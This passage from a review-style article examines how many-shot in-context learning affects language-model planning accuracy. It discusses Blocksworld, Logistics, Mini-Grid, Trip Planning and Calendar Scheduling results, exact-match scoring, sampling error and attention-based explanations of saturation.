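# Many-shot in-context learning and planning accuracy in long context windows

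## Many-shot prompts and planning problems

Many-shot in-context learning teaches a language model a task by placing dozens to thousands of solved examples in its prompt, the text it reads before answering. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, do not change. Since 2024, researchers have applied the method to planning, where the model must write a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Planning is a convenient test case because a program can check the answers and, for classical planning puzzles, another program can generate as many solved examples as the prompt will hold.

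### Examples in the prompt

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The prompt, which is everything the user gives the model, has to fit in that window.

In-context learning means that a model does a task better because of examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a line of English words, each followed by its French equivalent: the sea, oysters, the window. The line ends on "cheese" with the French missing, and the model should supply *fromage*. Nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation; the model has to pick up the task from the pairs. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) gives the general form:

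y′ = LLM(x′ | (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ))

Each x is a problem and each y is its solution. The new problem is x′, and y′ is the answer the model generates from x′ and all n pairs. Many papers call the pairs shots, demonstrations or exemplars.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. It distinguishes a zero-shot prompt, which has an instruction and no examples, from a one-shot prompt, which has one example, and a few-shot prompt, which has as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. It contrasts these with fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on solved problems of the target task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, and, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights.

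The term "many-shot" came into use as context windows grew, and later papers credit it to Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who published on the subject in 2024. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) cites their work as showing that hundreds or thousands of examples can substantially improve on few-shot prompts across various tasks. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) give this success as their reason for trying the method on planning. There is no fixed line between few-shot and many-shot, however. Brown and colleagues counted 100 examples as few-shot, *AdapShot* (2026) treats hundreds to thousands as typical of many-shot prompts, and *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* uses at most 128. An accuracy figure for many-shot prompting therefore means little without the number of examples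 in the prompt.

An answer can also include a chain of thought, which is written intermediate reasoning that comes before the result. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a prompt can elicit one simply by including reasoning steps in the examples or adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models need neither, because they are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single planning problem.

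### How much fits

That limit alone is 32 times GPT-3's whole context window of 2,048 tokens. Four years later, GPT-4o had a window of 128,000. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models went from 200,000 to a million in 2025, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded at the time, and leading models now usually have about a million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 has one million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million is about 2,500 pages.

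In Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the examples share a window of about a million tokens with the rest of the prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer, according to a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*.

*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen et al., 2025) links many-shot prompting to the growth of context windows, and planning prompts illustrate the link. The largest prompts in *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra et al., 2024) contained 800 solved trip-planning problems and took up about 355,000 tokens, or about 440 per example. GPT-3's context window could have held four of these examples, but not a new problem and its answer as well. A current model could take the entire set of 1,600 trip-planning problems, at roughly 700,000 tokens.

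### What a planning problem is

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can be taken, and effects that change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one that meets the goal. A planner is a program that searches for a plan.

The standard notation for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits a problem into two files. The domain file defines the types of objects, the relations that can hold between them, and the actions. The task file describes one case, with its particular objects, starting state and goal. In an example from Corrêa and colleagues, the domain file specifies that trucks can drive between connected cities and carry packages. A task file might then place a truck in Paris and set the goal of having a package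 in London.

Blocksworld is the best-known planning domain. A robot hand moves blocks that stand on a table or on one another. It holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if it is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. There are four actions. *Pick-up* lifts a block from the table, and *unstack* lifts a block off another block; both require an empty hand. *Put-down* sets the held block on the table, and *stack* sets it on another block, which must be clear.

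Bohnet and colleagues print a problem with three blocks. At the start A lies on B, C stands on the table, and the hand is empty. (B stands on the table too. The printed problem omits this fact, but no action in the plan depends on it.) The goal is a tower with C on B and A on C. Their plan has six actions:

| Action | Conditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack A from B | Hand empty, A on B, A clear: all true at the start | Hand holds A; B is clear |
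| 2. Put down A | Hand holds A: true since action 1 | A on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 3. Pick up C | Hand empty, C on the table, C clear: all true | Hand holds C |
| 4. Stack C on B | Hand holds C, B clear: B has been clear since action 1 | C on B, C clear; hand empty |
| 5. Pick up A | Hand empty, A on the table, A clear: all true | Hand holds A |
| 6. Stack A on C | Hand holds A, C clear: both true | A on C, C on B: the goal |

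Omitting action 2 makes the plan fail, even though only one line is missing. The hand lifts A off B and still holds it when the plan calls for picking up C, so the rules forbid that action. They also forbid stacking C on B, since the hand does not hold C, and picking up A, since the hand already holds it. Only the last action is allowed. Skipping the forbidden actions would leave A on C, C still on the table and B standing alone, which also misses the goal.

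This makes planning hard for a model that writes its answer immediately. As Bohnet and colleagues describe the task, the model has to produce the whole plan at once, without checking along the way whether each move is possible.

### Failure and scoring

Bohnet and colleagues sort failed plans into three types. A plan may contain a forbidden action, like the attempt to pick up C with a full hand. It may follow every rule but not reach the goal, as the plan above would if it stopped after action 4, with A still on the table. Or it may include an action that does not exist in the domain, such as swapping two blocks. When they fine-tuned a small Gemini model on package deliveries and tested it on 500 problems, 317 plans were valid, 57 broke a rule, 125 did not reach the goal and one included a nonexistent action. In Blocksworld, they found no failures of this last type.

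There are two ways to score a plan. One is to use a plan validator, a program that steps through the plan as the table does, checks each action's conditions when that action comes up, and tests the goal at the end. Corrêa and colleagues use a validator called VAL and accept any valid plan, however long. If the model first lifted C, set it down again and then carried out the six actions above, VAL would accept the eight-action plan.

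Exact match compares the model's answer with one stored solution, so the eight-action plan would fail. The method is fair only when a problem has a single right answer, so Zheng and colleagues add constraints intended to leave each problem with one solution. In one of their trip-planning problems, the traveller wants to spend five days in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence within 14 days, with each travel day counting for both cities. A friend is waiting in Florence between days 9 and 14, and direct flights connect only Helsinki with Barcelona and Barcelona with Florence. The only possible order is therefore Helsinki, Barcelona, Florence. GPT-4o's plan started in Barcelona, went to Helsinki and then used a direct flight to Florence that does not exist.

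Another sample problem departs from this design because it has more than one valid answer. The task is to schedule a half-hour meeting between Harold, who is free all day, and Patrick, who has several engagements. The stored answer is 9:30, but noon would also suit both, and nothing in the printed problem requires the earliest slot. A model that proposed noon would get no credit. If the test set contains more problems like this one, exact match understates how well models schedule. It could also exaggerate the benefit of examples, because a model that has read enough of them might learn to choose the earliest slot and score higher without scheduling any better.

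Zheng and colleagues extract dates and cities from the answer by pattern matching, and they rely on the examples to show the model which template to follow. Some of the gain from the first few examples may therefore also come from the model following the template more closely rather than planning better.

### The test domains

Five domains carry most of the evidence on many-shot planning:

- Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks, usually three to seven of them, into a given configuration.
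- Logistics: deliver packages by truck within cities and by airplane between them.
- Mini-Grid: move a robot through rooms to a given cell, collecting the keys that open locked cells on the way.
- Trip Planning: put three to ten European cities in an order that respects dates, lengths of stay and direct flights.
- Calendar Scheduling: find a meeting time for two to seven people with existing appointments.

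The first three come from planning competitions and are written in PDDL. Bohnet and colleagues generate random problems for them and solve each one with a classical planner, Fast Downward, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. They produced about 28,000 for Blocksworld alone. They also use fixed templates to translate the problems into plain English, then translate the model's English plans back into PDDL so the validator can check them. Trip Planning and Calendar Scheduling come from *NATURAL PLAN*, are written only in English, and are scored by exact match.

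Their sample PDDL prompts contain task files and plans but no domain file, so they don't include rules such as the requirement that the hand be empty before it lifts a block. The model has to infer these rules from the solved examples or recall them from training. Corrêa and colleagues, by contrast, supply the domain file, two examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. An additional example may well help more in the first kind of prompt, where it is also evidence about the rules.

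### Number, content and length

Planning accuracy, the share of test problems that a model solves, may not keep rising as the prompt grows. More examples do not always raise accuracy even on simpler tasks. *AdapShot* reports that a small Llama model correctly answered 76% of the questions in one science quiz with 256 examples and 73% with 512.

A prompt's length depends on both the number of examples and their average length. According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, a geometry problem with its chain of thought can be about 30 times as long as an example from BANKING77, a set of short customer queries to a bank. A hundred such geometry problems may therefore take up as much of the context window as 3,000 BANKING77 examples. Lengths also differ within a single domain. One Mini-Grid prompt in Bohnet and colleagues' appendix contains a problem with 9 cells and another with 29. PDDL lists every connection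 between cells separately, so the first problem needs 20 such lines and the second needs 80.

Adding examples to a prompt may change accuracy for at least three reasons. A larger number of examples may show the pattern more clearly. The content of the new examples may also matter, since they may be easier or harder than the earlier ones, closer to the test problem, or the first to show a particular rule. Finally, the added length may reduce accuracy regardless of content, if the model makes poorer use of information spread over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

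An experimenter can separate these influences by changing one at a time, such as by padding a short prompt with irrelevant text to the length of a many-shot prompt, or by replacing the examples with others of the same length. Zheng and colleagues and Bohnet and colleagues, who published the best-known planning curves, plot accuracy against the number of examples without holding prompt length fixed. A fall in accuracy at the highest example counts could therefore come from the extra examples or from the extra tokens.

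## Planning accuracy as examples are added

The most detailed measurements come from two 2024 Google DeepMind papers, one by Bohnet and colleagues and one by Zheng and colleagues. Both test Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, models that Google and OpenAI have since replaced. No one seems to have published a rerun with hundreds of examples on a model from 2025 or 2026, so their accuracy curves can be only partly checked against newer work.

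Before 2024, context windows were too short to test how planning accuracy changes with many examples. *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models* (2022) tested the language model GPT-J on turning instructions into sequences of subgoals. GPT-J's recall rose steadily over the first examples and then levelled off, but the prompt could not fit many more.

### How the two teams tested

Bohnet and colleagues tested every PDDL domain in both PDDL and plain English, and checked the plans with a validator. The trends are similar in the two versions, though GPT-4 Turbo seems to do slightly better in English on Mini-Grid. The prompts contained from one to several hundred examples. They also tested a fourth model, Google's open Gemma 2 27B.

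Zheng and colleagues drew examples from 80% of their problems and tested on the remaining 20%, which came to 320 problems for Trip Planning and 200 for Calendar Scheduling. They used up to 800 examples and scored answers by exact match.

### Blocksworld, Logistics and Mini-Grid

With one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% of Blocksworld problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 26%, and GPT-4 Turbo solved almost none. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose to about 48% with 40 examples, then levelled off or fell. GPT-4 Turbo kept improving for longer and peaked at 43% with 200 examples.

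GPT-4 Turbo's near-zero score with one example is misleading. The same paper quotes its results on an older Blocksworld test by Valmeekam and colleagues, where, also with one example, it solved 49% of the problems with three blocks, 32% of those with four and 23% of those with five. The older prompts explain the actions in English, which those of Bohnet and colleagues do not, and the older problems stop at five blocks instead of seven. Even so, a model that solves nearly a quarter of the five-block problems after one example can evidently plan a little, so its near-zero score on the newer test must be largely due to the prompt. Bohnet and colleagues noticed that one-example prompts need careful wording and that longer prompts are more robust. They improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's results by replacing "My plan is as follows" with "Your plan as plain text without formatting". Better instructions may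 therefore have produced part of GPT-4 Turbo's climb to 43% without any further examples.

In Logistics, Gemini 1.5 Pro started at 43% accuracy in PDDL and 48% in English and improved consistently as the prompt grew. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash got slightly worse with the same examples. In Mini-Grid, all the models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 77% with 400 examples, the highest figure quoted in the paper for its many-shot curves.

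Difficulty has a large effect that these averages don't show. In a separate experiment, Bohnet and colleagues split Blocksworld and Logistics into easier and harder problems and compared one example with 70 or 30. The table gives their results when the examples were as difficult as the test problems. Gemini 1.0 S is a small, older model.

| Problems | Model | Accuracy with 1 example | Accuracy with many |
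|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.0% | 46.3% (70 examples) |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.4% | 35.7% (70) |
| | Gemini 1.0 S | 3.7% | 12.4% (70) |
| Blocksworld, 8–9 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.3% | 18.4% (70) |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.3% | 11.0% (70) |
| | Gemini 1.0 S | 1.4% | 1.7% (70) |
| Logistics, 1–2 packages | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.3% | 56.4% (30) |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.3% | 12.7% (30) |
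| | Gemini 1.0 S | 7.0% | 10.0% (30) |
| Logistics, 3–5 packages | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0% | 8.0% (30) |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.0% | 1.3% (30) |
| | Gemini 1.0 S | 0.0% | 0.7% (30) |

Nearly all the improvement is on the easier problems. Adding 30 examples changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by one point on problems with three to five packages, compared with 21 points on problems with one or two. None of the three models improved noticeably on problems with eight or nine blocks, although 70 examples with three to seven blocks did raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on them from 25.6% to 36.3%. Rising overall accuracy in a domain may therefore mean that the model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while it still fails on the hard ones.

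In the table, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 40.0% on Blocksworld with one example, but the text of the same paper gives 35%, so the figures may not be precise.

### Trip Planning and Calendar Scheduling

In the best-known result, Zheng and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Trip Planning rose steadily from 2.7% with one example to 39.9% with 800. The accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash peaked at 20 examples and then fell. On Calendar Scheduling, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved up to 400 examples and ended at about 50%, while the other two models again improved and then got worse.

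Bohnet and colleagues plot the same two tasks and find the same pattern. In their appendix, they report that on Calendar Scheduling GPT-4 Turbo scored 19% with one example, 64% with four and 71% with ten, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 39%, 50% and 58%. The scores with four examples are well above those of Zheng and colleagues, who report 41.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 34.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash with five. The test problems may differ, since the benchmark includes meetings between two people over as many as five working days, whereas Bohnet and colleagues mention only meetings of up to seven people. Whatever the reason, only the shapes of the curves are worth comparing between the two papers.

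### Most of the gain comes early

Gemini 1.5 Pro's trip-planning accuracy rose from 2.7% to 39.9% with hundreds of examples, but most of the gain came within the first five. When Zheng and colleagues ran the benchmark with five examples, the model scored 34.8%, which accounts for about 32 of the 37 points gained, or 86%. The comparison is rough because the five-example score covers all 1,600 problems, while the other two cover only the 320 in the test split. Still, no plausible correction for this difference would change the finding that most of the gain came early.

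Between one and five examples, each new example raised accuracy by about eight points. Between five and 800, it took about 156 more examples, or some 69,000 tokens, to raise accuracy by one point. The gain per doubling of the prompt also fell, from almost 14 points up to five examples to 0.7 points afterwards.

The pattern is more extreme in Calendar Scheduling. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.9% with five examples, and adding another 395 raised its score by about one percentage point.

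Blocksworld also shows a jump at the very start. Bohnet and colleagues report separate scores by number of blocks for Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example and with two:

| Problems | Version | 1 example | 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | Plain English | 38.5% | 58.5% |
| 4 blocks | PDDL | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| 5 blocks | Plain English | 32.4% | 53.9% |
| 5 blocks | PDDL | 32.0% | 50.9% |

Adding a second example raised accuracy by 21.5 points on five-block problems in English. On the Blocksworld curve, accuracy rises by only 13 points from one example to 40. The two figures come from different mixes of problems, but they suggest that the second example may account for much of that 13-point gain.

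GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on Calendar Scheduling rose from 19% to 64% with just three more examples. The model may have learned the form of the answer, since the scoring depends on a fixed template. That seems more likely than a sudden improvement in finding free slots.

A model may also have to learn the Trip Planning convention that a travel day counts for both cities. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) prints a problem in which the required stays in six cities add up to 23 days, but the trip lasts only 18. The totals match because the day of each of the five flights counts twice. The chain of thought from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B mentions the surplus and raises the possibility that some stays have to overlap. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*,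 found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count a travel day only towards the city of departure, which lowers their scores. They also report that GPT-5.4, given just the problem in plain language, solved 82.9% of the Calendar Scheduling problems and 5.3% of the Trip Planning ones. A misread convention is a more likely cause of this gap than trips being so much harder for the model to plan than meetings, and a solved itinerary would show how to count travel days.

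However, accuracy can remain low even with examples. GPT-4o scored 3.7% when given five examples, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its difficulty with flight connections and travel dates.

Exact-match scoring makes the early rise look steeper. An itinerary with one mistake scores zero, so a modest improvement on each constraint can produce a large improvement in the score. Suppose every problem has ten constraints, and a model satisfies each independently with the same probability. At 70% per constraint, it gets all ten right in 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of cases, and at 90%, in 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9%. These figures happen to be very close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores with one and five examples. Real constraints are not independent, but the arithmetic shows that a model's exact-match score can grow thirteenfold even if the model already satisfied most constraints.

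For Trip Planning, Zhang and colleagues replaced exact match with the share of constraints that a plan satisfies. By this measure, GPT-4o scored 55.7% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The set-up differs from the one in which it scored 3.7%, but the gap indicates how much partial success exact match can miss.

Learning the answer format cannot explain all of the improvement from added examples. In PDDL, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote valid plans for 45% of the four-block problems after one example, so it had largely understood what a plan should look like. The second example left that score unchanged but raised the five-block score by 19 points. If the second example had fixed trouble with the format, both scores should have improved. It must have helped in some other way, unless the difference between the two sizes is due to chance in small samples.

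### Sampling error

Accidents of that kind are a serious possibility, since all these scores come from a limited number of test problems. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n problems, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The measured score falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For 320 problems and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/320) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 39.9% with 800 examples is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between about 34.5% and 45.3%.

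The rise from 2.7% to 39.9% is far too large to be chance, but the gain after the fifth example, from 34.8% to 39.9%, is less certain. The standard error is 1.2 points for the 34.8% score, which covers 1,600 problems, and 2.7 points for the 39.9% score. The difference of 5.1 points therefore has a standard error of √(2.7² + 1.2²), or about 3.0 points. If the later examples had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would still occur about one time in eleven. The late gain is probably real, because accuracy improved steadily over several prompt sizes, which is better evidence than two isolated scores. However, the gain is small, and its size can't be estimated well from these data.

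The Calendar Scheduling test split has 200 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points at 50% accuracy, so a one-point gain after the fifth example is indistinguishable from no gain.

Bohnet and colleagues seem to have used about 300 problems per test, because one of their tables gives a score of 0.331%, which corresponds to one success in 302. If so, the difference between two Blocksworld scores has a standard error of about four points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rise from 35% to 48% is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo's best score, 48% against 43%, could be luck. Gemini 1.5 Flash's fall in Logistics from 18.3% to 12.7% could be too, since it is just under twice its standard error. The jump on five-block problems in English is also unlikely to be luck, even though the set seems to be smaller. The two percentages fit a set of 102 problems,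 of which the model solved 33 with one example and 55 with two, a difference of about three standard errors.

These calculations assume that each score comes from a separate set of problems. When two prompts are tested on the same problems, only the problems with different outcomes affect the comparison. If the outcomes differed on 60 of 320 problems, the standard error of the difference would be √60/320, or 2.4 points, compared with 3.9 from the simple calculation. The number of differing outcomes cannot be worked out from the published averages, so the simple figure is best treated as a cautious estimate.

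The highest point on an accuracy curve tends to overstate the model's true accuracy, because picking the highest score favours measurements that were high by chance. If a model's true accuracy is the same at six prompt lengths, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2.7 points, the best of the six scores will on average be about 3.5 points too high, and the curve will appear to decline after it. The claim that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash decline after 20 examples is safer than this suggests, since the accuracy of both models falls in both tasks, but the exact location of the peak is much less certain.

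The formula also leaves out the choice of examples. In Logistics, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 35.3% on the easier problems when given one example with one or two packages, and 57.6% when the example had three to five packages. Using the harder example raised accuracy as much as going from one easy example to 30. A one-example score is a weak baseline for any curve because it depends on which example is used as well as on the number of examples.

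### Further measurements on Gemini 1.5 Pro

Two later Google DeepMind papers repeat parts of the experiment with the same model family. In *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to choose examples and used random ones as a baseline. They tested 300 problems per task. With random examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 43% of the Blocksworld problems, five percentage points below the peak of the 2024 curve.

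Their Trip Planning result is harder to reconcile with the earlier one. Random examples worked best when the prompt contained 40, although the team also tried larger prompts, while Zheng and colleagues found improvement up to 800. Each study used about 300 test problems, so a gain of a few points after the fortieth example could easily appear in one study and not the other. The disagreement is a further reason to regard the late part of the Trip Planning curve as nearly flat.

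Zhao and colleagues also tested harder Blocksworld problems, with eight to 20 blocks, using examples that had only three to seven. Four random examples gave the best result on these problems. In Tetris, a PDDL domain that the 2024 papers do not cover, the model reached only 5.7% accuracy with random examples. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 on Blocksworld, and found that improvement with more random examples can be unstable.

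*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct rerun. It mainly covers a model that checks its own plans, but it also plots accuracy without such checks for zero to 64 examples. The models are versions from October 2024. Accuracy in Blocksworld and Mini-Grid began to level off at eight examples and dipped slightly at 32. In Logistics, it stopped improving after two.

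The Logistics result contradicts the earlier curve, on which Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving as examples were added. This may be because the newer prompts include the domain file, which the older sample prompts lack, so the model has less to infer from examples. With the domain file and 16 examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 57.2% (± 3.1 points) of the Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, nine points more than in the older experiment with 40 examples. The newer version of the model may also explain some of this gain, and the published results do not separate its effect from that of the domain file. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that more examples might have helped in Mini-Grid and Logistics.

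On Blocksworld problems of this size, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46%, 48% and 57% in tests with between 16 and 70 examples, and 43% in the random baseline of Zhao and colleagues. This 14-point spread is as large as the gain from increasing the number of examples from one to 40. The wording of the prompt, the version of the model and whether the prompt includes the rules can matter as much as that increase.

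### Which curves rise, level off or fall

| Domain | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rises to about 40 examples, then flat or falling; flat from 8 when the prompt includes the rules | Rises to 200, from a start that the prompt depressed | Higher with 70 examples than with one |
| Logistics | Rises; flat from 2 when the prompt includes the rules | Falls slightly | Falls slightly |
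| Mini-Grid | Rises to 400; flat from 8 in the later test | Rises | Rises |
| Trip Planning | Rises steeply to 5, then slowly if at all | Peaks at 20, then falls | Peaks at 20, then falls |
| Calendar Scheduling | Rises to 5, then nearly flat up to 400 | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |

Mini-Grid provides the strongest evidence for very long prompts, because every model in the 2024 experiment improved on it and the longest prompt produced the highest quoted score. Its problems vary widely in layout, and more examples cover more layouts, which may explain the improvement, although the experiment does not show this. The later experiment weakens the evidence, because accuracy levelled off at eight examples in prompts that went up to 64.

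The differences between models are at least as large as those between domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro shows no clear loss from a longer prompt, except perhaps in Blocksworld. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash lose accuracy in three of the five domains. Bohnet and colleagues read this as a sign that Gemini 1.5 Pro makes better use of a long context. That is plausible, but the experiments do not separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of the number of examples.

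### Newer models

Few recent studies vary the number of examples, and those that do use very few. *M³P-R1* (2026) tests motion planning, in which models write code that a mathematical solver turns into movements. It compares one, two and four examples across several models and finds no consistent improvement in how often the models use the solver's functions correctly, write code that runs or solve the task. The paper concludes that in-context learning does not scale on these tasks, but four examples are too few to support such a general claim. The result does show that the early jump seen in Trip Planning does not occur on every planning task.

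Some newer models score so high on the old benchmarks without examples that adding examples could help only slightly. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, given only the problem, solved 98.4% of the Trip Planning problems and 93.0% of the Calendar Scheduling ones. It also reached 96.8% in Logistics and 97.0% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. They averaged three runs of 50 problems and had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge the answers, so a difference of a few points means little. Measuring the effect of added examples on such models would require harder problems, such as the large Blocksworld and Logistics tasks on which 70 or 30 examples of equal difficulty had almost no effect in 2024.

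GPT-5.4 is the exception, at 5.3% in Trip Planning. If two or three solved itineraries raised that score to match its Calendar Scheduling score, that would be strong evidence that the steep part of the 2024 curve came mostly from learning a convention. If it needed hundreds, the original reading of the curve would be much more plausible.

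## Why more examples help, and why the gain shrinks or reverses

Planning accuracy levelled off after a few examples in some of the 2024 tests and fell in others. Research on in-context learning offers explanations for both patterns, but nearly all of it uses classification, question answering, arithmetic or artificial puzzles, so applying it to planning takes some inference. Saturation is the point after which more examples no longer raise accuracy, and interference is a fall in accuracy caused by adding examples.

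### How the examples reach the answer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. In most models, information from earlier tokens can reach a later token only through attention. The model computes a query vector for the later token, compares it with a key vector for every earlier token, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values of the earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel.

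If one passage holds the information needed for an answer, its share of the attention is, in the notation of Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*,

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the passage's score and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else in the prompt. Suppose s* is 10 and every unrelated token scores 0. The passage gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 unrelated tokens and 18% among 100,000. Adding one near-copy that also scores 10 to the shorter prompt cuts the share from 96% to 49%. Unrelated text costs little until there is a great deal of it, whereas similar text competes at once.

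Competition between examples may be harmless, because attention split among examples of the same rule still picks up that rule. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the examples' contributions combine, using function vectors, which earlier researchers had discovered. A function vector is the summed output of certain attention heads at the last token of the prompt. Injecting it while the model processes a prompt without examples makes the model do the task, such as naming a country's capital.

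To isolate one example's contribution, the team blocked the last token's access to all the other examples. They then checked whether the vector of the full prompt was a weighted sum of the separate ones:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The sum closely approximated the true vector. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction, and injecting the sum reproduced most of the true vector's effect. The main results are for a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on simple word-to-word tasks with three to ten examples. The team also ran a preliminary check with 20 examples on two tasks, but a many-shot prompt has far more examples than that.

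If contributions keep adding up in this way, averaging alone produces diminishing returns. Suppose each example's vector is the true task vector plus an independent error of size σ. The average of n such vectors has an error of σ/√n. Going from one example to five removes 55% of the original error, and the next 795 examples remove another 41% of it.

However, not all examples get the same weight. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two out of three examples were ambiguous, fitting more than one rule. For instance, a word that a capitalisation rule leaves unchanged also fits the rule "copy the input". The heads paid more attention to the unambiguous examples, and more so when the examples could attend to one another. An example's usefulness therefore depends on which wrong rules it excludes. In Blocksworld, a solved problem in which every block starts clear on the table also fits a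 rule that lets the hand lift any block. A plan that first removes a covering block is evidence against that rule.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

A few examples should be enough when a model can already do a task and only needs to recognise which task it is and what form the answer should take. A model may need many more if the examples contain a rule it does not know. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, trace this distinction to a 2023 study by Pan and colleagues, which suggests that large numbers of examples continue to help when a model is learning a task.

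Much of the early gain on common benchmarks seems to come from recognition. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on eight tasks with up to 32 examples in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP, which uses F1 (overlap with the right answer), and translation, which uses BLEU (similarity to a reference translation).

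| Task | Baseline | 4 examples | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science quiz) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science quiz) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| FDA (extracting facts from documents) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| SWDE (extracting facts from websites) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| DROP (reading and calculating) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
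| English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| German to English | 44.8 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The model cannot have learned the science behind the rest of ARC-Challenge from four quiz questions, so the jump from 39% to 94% must come mostly from learning how to answer. The continued gains on DROP and SWDE could more plausibly come from learning more than how to answer, but they are small.

Larger prompts can also keep improving the form of the answers after accuracy levels off. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, which sorts requests into 151 categories. Accuracy stopped improving fairly early, but the number of answers that named a nonexistent category kept falling.

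*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) proposes a way to measure learning separately. It tests models that read images as well as text, first with the normal labels and then with remapped ones, so that a model without examples can only guess. If A(K) is the accuracy with K examples, then

robustness = A_normal(K) − A_normal(0)

learning = A_remapped(K) − A_remapped(0)

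A model that ignores the examples and answers from prior knowledge can score about zero on both robustness and learning. A model can also learn the remapped rule while getting worse on the normal labels. For some of the models, accuracy on the normal labels falls as examples are added, in the worst cases to below chance.

The planning curves do not separate the two effects. Changing a rule in Blocksworld, for example by letting the hand hold two blocks, would show how much a model can learn from solved problems alone.

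### Looking up similar examples or combining them all

A model given 1,000 examples could find the few that resemble the new problem and copy their answers, or it could work out a general rule from all of them.

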